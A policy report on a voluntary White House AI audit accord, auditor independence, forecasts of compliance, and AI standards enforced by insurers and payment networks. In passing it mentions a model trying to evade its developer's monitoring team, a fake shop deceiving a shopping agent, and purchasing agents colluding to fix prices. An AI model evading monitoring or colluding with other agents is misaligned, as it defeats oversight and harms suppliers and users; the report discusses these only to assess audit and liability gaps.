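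Nvidia gave up the least. It sells chips to the other signatories, and the agreement protected those sales by letting them keep building. Google and SpaceX would have stood out if they had refused a short pledge in front of the president and the press. Huang's work before the lunch may have helped, because it let each guest expect the others to sign.

The White House gained a public answer to worries about AI without issuing a regulation. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

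The extra cost to a rival is small while each company can choose its own auditor and scope. Demanding criteria from the task force would raise that cost, and a company that already had good controls might then lobby for those criteria. That would make disagreements among the six much more visible.

### Does the pledge ward off stricter law?

The veto model gives a reason to think the Accord could make a strict law harder to pass. Before the Accord, the status quo on outside audits was close to 0. If the president's position is 35, he would have accepted any law up to 70, which is Congress's position in the table. The Accord moved the status quo to about 25, so he should now reject anything above 45, because the Accord is closer to what he wants. On these scores, a one-page voluntary text lowered the limit on how strict a law could pass from 70 to 45.

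That holds only while the president regards the Accord as real. If the companies ignored it, the status quo would move back towards 0 and the limit would rise towards 70 again. Even a signatory that cares only about avoiding regulation therefore has good reason to hire an auditor publicly, but less reason to let the auditor publish anything.

A weak law could protect the companies more effectively, because if Congress passed one at exactly 35, the president would veto every later change. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. A defender could reply that Congress sometimes strengthens a law after an accident, and that even a weak law creates an office with staff who understand the subject.

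Events since September only partly support the model. The Accord did not stop members of Congress from proposing tougher laws, and the two strongest bills both came after it. Schiff had already argued, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that legislation should require independent monitors inside AI companies. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. But proposing a bill is much easier than passing one, and the model is about what the president would sign. A presidential veto, or a signature on a bill above 45, would be a far better test.

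### Who may audit, and against what

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might give a team of specialists several months with its models and records. The other might ask the consultants who designed its controls to confirm that the paperwork is complete.

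Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept outside review of their own work. She also suggests accreditation where appropriate. Schellman, the company she runs, sells accredited AI audits, so it could gain from such rules because more developers would need audits and fewer competitors could offer them. Small research groups that are good at finding flaws in models might not have the right certificate. Still, her main point is correct, as anyone can check by reading the Accord.

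Part of the dispute is between accountants and security assessors, who know how to check whether a company follows its procedures and keeps evidence, and technical evaluators, who know how to make a model misbehave. Desai argues that audits need both kinds of expertise, and cites a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter.

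The chemical industry's experience supports combining them, since Responsible Care's audits of management systems had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a developer has a monitoring team without testing whether that team would notice a model trying to evade it. The wording from December makes this more likely, because the White House says only that the auditor will "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

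Payment is another weak point. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh finding in the first year ends the contract, the auditor loses $8 million in future fees. Having more clients reduces the pressure to be lenient, and so does a rule that the developer can't dismiss its auditor without telling the task force why. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on outside organisations, while SAFE uses government staff, who don't need to win the company's business but may lack its technical knowledge.

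### The antitrust suit

Eleven days before the signing, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

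The suit came too early to challenge the Accord, but it could affect how the signatories carry it out. A promise that each company will hire its own auditor does not limit what anyone sells, but a promise that nobody will release a model until an auditor approves it looks much more like competitors agreeing to hold back products. A president's signature does not by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law. Their lawyers are therefore likely to accept hiring auditors but be cautious about making releases depend on an auditor's approval, even when the engineers want that.

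The companies could avoid most of this risk if a government agency wrote the criteria, because each company would then be following an official rule. The chip card case also suggests that a lawsuit doesn't necessarily stop a standard, since the networks' liability rule survived ten years of litigation.

### Computing the result

The weights in the actor table add up to 204. The weighted mean position is 48, which corresponds to shared rules and a confidential result. The weighted median is 35, which is only a little stricter than the Accord. Both are well below 75, where publication starts.

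| Change to the table | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 35 |
| Signatories' weight is half as large | 51 | 35 |
| Signatories' weight is twice as large | 44 | 35 |
| Congress's position is 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Congress's attention rises to 70% | 51 | 40 |
| White House's attention falls to 10% | 51 | 40 |
| White House's position rises to 60 | 54 | 60 |

The White House's position affects the result much more than the signatories' exact weight or how strict Congress is, both of which barely matter. If the White House moves from 35 to 60, the median rises by 25 points and the limit on what the president would sign rises from 45 to 95.

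The row in which the White House loses interest could mislead. The mean would rise slightly because a cautious actor would have left the discussion, but the task force is also the only body pressing the companies to meet deadlines. The averages describe the rule that actors might agree on. The forecasts for practised and verified audits need a separate estimate of whether companies would follow that rule.

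#### From the table to probabilities

Suppose there is an even chance that the White House keeps pressing the companies through 2027.

**Announced.** Five of the seven signatories have promised audits, so one more is enough. If the White House keeps pressing, there is perhaps a 90 percent chance that Microsoft or Amazon makes the same promise and no signatory withdraws. If it loses interest, the chance is about 60 percent. The average is 75 percent.

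Each company that has promised an audit might have a 90 percent chance of finishing one by the end of 2027 with White House pressure, and a 50 percent chance without it. The average of 70 percent is higher than the 53 to 60 percent that companies managed on the earlier White House and Seoul pledges, because the new pledge has nearer deadlines and lets each company choose an easy audit.

If only six companies have promised, all six must finish. With pressure, the chance is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent. If all seven have promised, one can fail, and the chance rises to 85 percent. Taking the two cases as equally likely gives 69 percent. The same calculation without pressure gives 4 percent. Multiplying the 69 and 4 percent figures by the chance that at least six companies promise gives 62 percent with pressure and 2 percent without, for an average of 32 percent.

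**Verified.** A rule requiring published findings would be 27 points above the weighted mean. If the table were as reliable as the data on EU decisions, the chance of a miss that large in that direction would be about 10 percent. Given such a rule, there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that six companies would comply before the end of 2027. The combined chance is 5 percent, and the possibility that so many companies would publish voluntarily raises it very little.

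It is far more likely that two companies will publish findings than that six will. OpenAI and Anthropic gain the most from looking open, and a company with a good result has a strong reason to publish it.

The estimates below are this report's own, made on 6 December 2026.

| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early check | By 31 January 2027, will at least five of the six Accord signatories have publicly named an auditor hired under it? | 35% |
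| Announced | By 31 December 2027, will at least six of the seven developers have publicly promised regular outside audits of their safety controls? | 75% |
| Practised | By the same date, will an outside auditor have completed such an audit at six or more of them? | 30% |
| Verified | By the same date, will auditors have published signed findings on six or more of them? | 5% |
| Verified, smaller group | Will they have done so for at least two? | 55% |
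| Norm | Will nearly all frontier developers, including Chinese ones, have regular outside audits that are costly to drop? | 1% |

The companies' own websites and the auditors' published statements settle the first five. A White House announcement that everyone has complied would not be enough. The probability for the early check is well below the odds that a single company reaches the practised level, because the Accord lets a company hire an auditor without naming it publicly.

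### Events that would change the estimates

- **Microsoft or Amazon signs the Accord.** The announced estimate would rise to about 95 percent, and the practised one to about 40 percent.
- **The January standards define who may audit and set a date for the first report.** The practised estimate would rise to about 45 percent. If the standards also required publication, the verified estimate would rise to 20 percent or more.
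- **The January deadline passes and the task force does nothing.** This would suggest that the White House is losing interest. The practised estimate would fall to about 15 percent.
- **An AI model causes a serious accident that an audit could plausibly have prevented.** The analyst should redo the whole table, because the White House might change its position as well as its attention. If the accident happened at a company that had just passed an audit, the argument would probably move from whether to audit to who is competent to do it.
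- **A signatory dismisses its auditor after an unfavourable finding.** The practised estimate might barely change, but the estimate for published findings at two companies should fall, unless the others responded by publishing theirs.
- **A court allows the antitrust suit to proceed on grounds that also cover meetings about safety standards.** Shared criteria would become less likely unless a government agency took over the drafting.
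- **The president signs a law requiring audits.** The date on which the duty starts matters most. A law that takes effect in 2028 would encourage some companies to begin early, but it could also give the rest a reason to wait for the official criteria.

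## Mapping AI standards enforced by buyers, insurers and payment networks

The White House Accord has no penalties, but a company that breaks a commercial partner's rules can lose a customer, an insurance policy or the ability to accept card payments. Commercial partners could therefore spread an AI standard without a new law. In late 2026, three candidates to spread this way are ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that some business customers ask for; AIUC-1, which links a safety audit to insurance; and the protocols that record what a shopper has allowed an AI agent to buy.

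### ISO/IEC 42001 and its buyers

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI. To get certified, an organisation first chooses which products and departments the certificate will cover. Its managers approve an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. Staff then assess each system's risks and its likely effects on people. They also go through 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and write down which apply and why. An outside certification body checks the documents first and then whether people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

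Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all had certificates for some of their AI products by the end of 2025. Microsoft also asks some of its suppliers of AI systems for one. Large customers benefit from this because reading a certificate is much cheaper than sending staff to inspect every supplier. Suppliers also benefit if one audit replaces fifty questionnaires.

The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI and that an auditor found people following it. It doesn't show that a model passed a test, because the standard sets no limits on a model's capabilities or failure rate. A company could correctly record that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, decide that the risk is acceptable, and keep its certificate. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness, and so does EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. The certificate also may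 not cover the product a customer is buying.

ISO/IEC 42001 has little legal support. Colorado's 2024 AI law named it among the frameworks that could help a company defend itself, but Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the state replaced that law in May 2026 with one based on disclosure. Without a legal benefit, the certificate's value depends on buyer demand, and a buyer in a hurry can accept a supplier without one.

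### Can insurers price AI risk?

Insurers could enforce standards more strictly, because they lose money when a policyholder has an accident. They can refuse cover, charge more, or require an audit first. So far, many have responded to AI by limiting their exposure. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

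Others sell AI cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist firm, began selling AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. AIUC links insurance to a standard most directly, through its AIUC-1 standard. An AI agent undergoes an audit and technical tests of security, safety, reliability and other areas, and the results help an insurer decide whether to cover it and on what terms.

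This works well only if certified agents cause fewer losses and the insurer can tell. Suppose an uncertified company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large claim each year, and certification halves it. An insurer with 2,000 companies of each kind would expect two claims a year from the uncertified group and one from the certified group. Such small numbers vary a lot by luck, so in about 39 percent of years the certified companies would make at least as many claims as the uncertified ones.

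The insurer could wait for more data, but developers replace their models every few months, so a claim from three years ago may be of little use in pricing cover for today's product. Many losses may also occur at once, because a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders, whereas house fires in different towns are mostly independent. AI insurers can set prices using test results and expert judgement, as insurers do for other new risks, but they don't yet have the long record of claims they would need to tell whether meeting AIUC-1 justifies a discount.

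### How a shopper's permission reaches the shop

Card payments have better data. The protocols for AI agents are meant to add a record of what the shopper told the agent to do, which ordinary payment records lack.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for no more than $120 and then goes to work. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed records called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps:

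1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One describes what it may buy, and the other describes how it may pay and how much.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows these limits to the shopper, who signs them. The mandates name this agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the job allows.
3. The agent finds shoes for $110. The shop signs the contents of the basket.
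4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact basket, using a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the price or the items.
5. The shop checks the basket against the first mandate. The company that holds the card details, and the card network where there is one, check the payment against the second before they release a payment credential.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

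If the shopper is still there when the agent finds the shoes, they approve the final basket and the open mandates aren't needed. In both cases ordinary software has to do the checking, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly a way for an agent to prove its identity to a shop. The developer registers the agent with Visa, which lists its public key in a directory, and the agent signs each message it sends to a shop. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, the message includes a label for browsing or paying, a time limit and a number that works only once. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, looks up the key and checks all of these, so a thief who copies the message can't use it again. The agent can also send data that links the shopper to an existing account at the shop, VentureBeat reports. Visa's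 network rules cover the cardholder's permission. According to Chargeflow's summary, they require the agent's provider to verify the cardholder's identity and get consent, require instructions to have an expiry date, and allow the agent to use only criteria the cardholder has set.

According to Eco, a shopper using Mastercard's Agent Pay registers the agent in their bank's app and sets a maximum spend, the permitted shops and how long the permission lasts. The bank asks Mastercard for a token, a substitute card number that carries those limits, and the network checks them before it authorises a payment. Mastercard is adding Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, to provide signed proof of what the shopper approved.

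OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a narrower token that works only at one shop and for one basket total, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, and the AI model never receives the card details. OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Wallet gets its tokens from the card networks. The shopper reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026).

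### Backers and actual use

| Protocol | Main backers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, then the FIDO Alliance | Open specification, still in development |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Live purchases with a few European shops since July |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Live with some banks, and expanded in September |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Open source, though OpenAI quickly moved away from its first checkout |

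The four have moved closer together, though none has fully merged with another. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the Alliance's technology chief, describes AP2 as the way to express permission and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it. The Alliance's payments working group has chairs from both Mastercard and Visa. The two networks' protocols also use the same method for signing an agent's messages. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks are working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

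EMVCo, which manages the chip card standard, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September. The draft matters more than the number of protocols because the card networks own EMVCo and could write its specifications into their rules. Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the companies working on another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS predicts that no single protocol will win. That seems right for the next few years, since the protocols do partly different jobs and a large payment processor can support several.

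AI agents already make real purchases, but these are probably still a tiny share of all purchases. Visa's partners had completed only hundreds of agent transactions by December 2025. In April, an American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that there had "probably been as many press releases" as transactions. The newsletter TinyFish reports that by July, agents were buying from four European merchants with cards from more than 30 issuers. ChatGPT Wallet launched on 13 November, at first only for American ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

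Shoppers may slow adoption. In a Mastercard survey, only 9 percent were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. Older security systems are also an obstacle. FBT Gibbons points out that 3-D Secure checks for signs of a human shopper, such as typing. An agent in a data centre shows none of these, so the bank may ask for a one-time code that the agent can't receive. Shops can also block an agent by accident if their software mistakes it for an attacker. These obstacles are implementation vetoes, even though most of the people who impose them don't object to agents.

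### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

A signed mandate is good evidence when an agent breaks its limits, but it helps much less when the agent stays within them and still makes a bad choice. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who doesn't say how long the connection must be. The agent books a flight that matches every instruction but leaves only an hour, which is too little time to clear customs, recheck the bags and catch the next flight.

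American law treats debit and credit cards differently. Goodwin argues that a shopper who gives an agent their debit card details has authorised what it does, even if it goes beyond what they wanted. Chargeflow considers this less settled, because no regulator has said whether software counts as a person with authority to pay. With a credit card, a shopper can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the shopper wins, the shop usually bears the loss.

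| What happened | What the permission record shows | Who probably pays in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends $150 despite a $120 limit | The agent exceeded its permission | Unclear: the shopper, the shop or the agent's provider |
| The agent buys trail shoes when the shopper wanted road shoes | Nothing wrong, if the instructions only said "running shoes" | The shopper, unless the shop accepts a return or a credit card dispute succeeds |
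| A fake shop tricks the agent and sends nothing | A valid purchase | The shop's side, through an ordinary chargeback |
| The same fake shop takes payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar | A valid purchase, if there is a record at all | The shopper, because there is no chargeback |

Visa has announced a liability rule for agent payments. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for these payments to 18 April, and Chargeflow reports that the October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action that an agent's provider takes. The rules add no separate dispute procedure, so shoppers can still use the existing ones. By contrast, American Express promised in April to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it. In its published principles, Mastercard asks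 for clear intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but doesn't say who is liable.

None of these moves losses to whichever side has the weaker technology, as the liability shift for chip cards did. Visa's rule leaves the loss with the shopper, who can't improve the agent. The American Express promise comes closer because only registered agents qualify, but it rewards registration rather than punishing the lack of it, much as 3-D Secure offered relief from liability to shops that used it. American Express can make such a promise more easily than Visa because it issues many of its own cards and doesn't need to persuade thousands of banks to pay.

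A true liability shift would make the agent's provider pay if it could not produce a signed record that covered the purchase. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a year, averaging $60, and one in 200 is wrong. The losses come to $300,000. Better permission checks that cost $100,000 and prevent half of those losses would save the provider $150,000, so they would be worth buying. But a provider that doesn't pay for mistakes gains nothing directly from the checks and may leave them out, unless it worries about losing customers.

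Several people want losses to be allocated differently. At a November conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Britain's Treasury has asked whether its payment rules need to change. On 11 November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let shoppers choose whether an agent must confirm all, some or none of their purchases. It would apply 12 months after taking effect, so it is unlikely to settle many disputes before 2029.

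### Which standard has the best chance?

The chip card case suggested three conditions for commercial enforcement: a measurable loss, one rule-maker or several that act together, and no easy way to avoid the rules.

| Standard | Measurable loss | Single rule-maker | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Weak: a buyer rarely knows what harm the certificate prevented | No: each buyer sets its own terms | Easy: the supplier can sell to someone else |
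| AIUC-1 and other insurance standards | Partial: claims have a price, but there are few of them | No: insurers compete and write different exclusions | Easy: most companies can go without AI cover or buy it elsewhere |
| Permission records for agent payments | Strong for overspending, weaker for a poor choice | Nearly: a few networks that already work together | Hard for a shop that needs cards, easier for an agent that can pay in stablecoins |

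Agent payments come out clearly ahead, and their weakest point is that providers can leave the card networks. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins within seconds. A provider that found the card rules too expensive could move some purchases there. Because x402 payments have no chargeback, most shoppers would lose protection as well as card rewards, which should keep ordinary shopping on cards for now. Payments between software services, often for a few cents, are more likely to move to x402.

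The probabilities below are this report's estimates, made on 5 December 2026. The norm column gives the chance that, by the end of 2030, nearly all firms in the relevant market will follow the standard and would lose business if they stopped.

| Rank | Standard | Early check, by 31 December 2027 | Early check | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission records | Visa's and Mastercard's public rules both require agent providers to keep a record of what the user authorised | 70% | 60% |
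| 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | At least six of the seven developers in the audit forecast hold a certificate that covers a general-purpose model or a product built on one | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | Insurance standards | At least three of the ten largest American commercial liability insurers publicly offer better terms to companies certified against a named AI standard | 10% | 5% |

Readers can settle the early checks by consulting the networks' rulebooks, the certificates and the insurers' published terms. The first check depends mostly on Mastercard, since Visa's rules already require records. Mastercard has built the technology, and writing the duty into its public rules would take little effort. The estimate for the norm is lower because shoppers may not want agents to buy things for them, and a standard is easy to drop if its market stays tiny.

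The card networks are less likely to shift liability than to require record-keeping. There is about a 30 percent chance that Visa, Mastercard or American Express will have published a rule by the end of 2027 that makes a shop or an agent's provider pay because it lacks the required record. The networks set the chip deadline four years ahead, so they could announce a rule well before it takes effect. But fraud had already cost billions when they set that deadline, and agents' mistakes have not caused losses on that scale. The merchants' lawsuit over the chip deadline also gives the networks a reason to avoid announcing the same rule together. A wave of disputes after ChatGPT Wallet reaches more people would raise the estimate to perhaps 50 percent.

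### Harms that no commercial partner pays for

A fair objection to this approach is that commercial partners enforce only the standards that protect themselves. A card network wants shoppers to trust cards and shops to keep accepting them, but it has much less reason to care about people who aren't involved in the payment.

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes purchasing agents for different buyers that agree on a maximum price to pay suppliers. Suppose the agents of ten hotel chains all refuse to pay more than $8 for a towel that would sell for $10 in a competitive market. On 100,000 towels, the suppliers would lose $200,000. The authorization records would show no problem, because every purchase would match its buyer's instructions and carry a valid signature, and no hotel would ask for its money back.

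ISO/IEC 42001 asks organisations to consider effects on society, but customers who request the certificate mainly want a reliable supplier. If a certified developer's hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the employer that bought it may not notice, and the applicants have no contract with the developer.

Insurance is the best answer to the objection, because a liability policy pays people outside the contract. An insurer that expects to compensate those applicants has a reason to test the tool for bias. This incentive exists only where the law makes the policyholder pay, the victims can prove their case and the policy doesn't exclude AI. It also stops at the policy's limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for precautions that only reduce the damage above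 that limit.

Commercial enforcement could still reduce some wider harms by accident. Visa can disqualify an agent's provider, and a provider that fears this may improve its security everywhere, just as shops that protected card numbers also made other customer data safer. But Visa would have little commercial reason to act if the same company's model helped someone break into a hospital and no card was involved.
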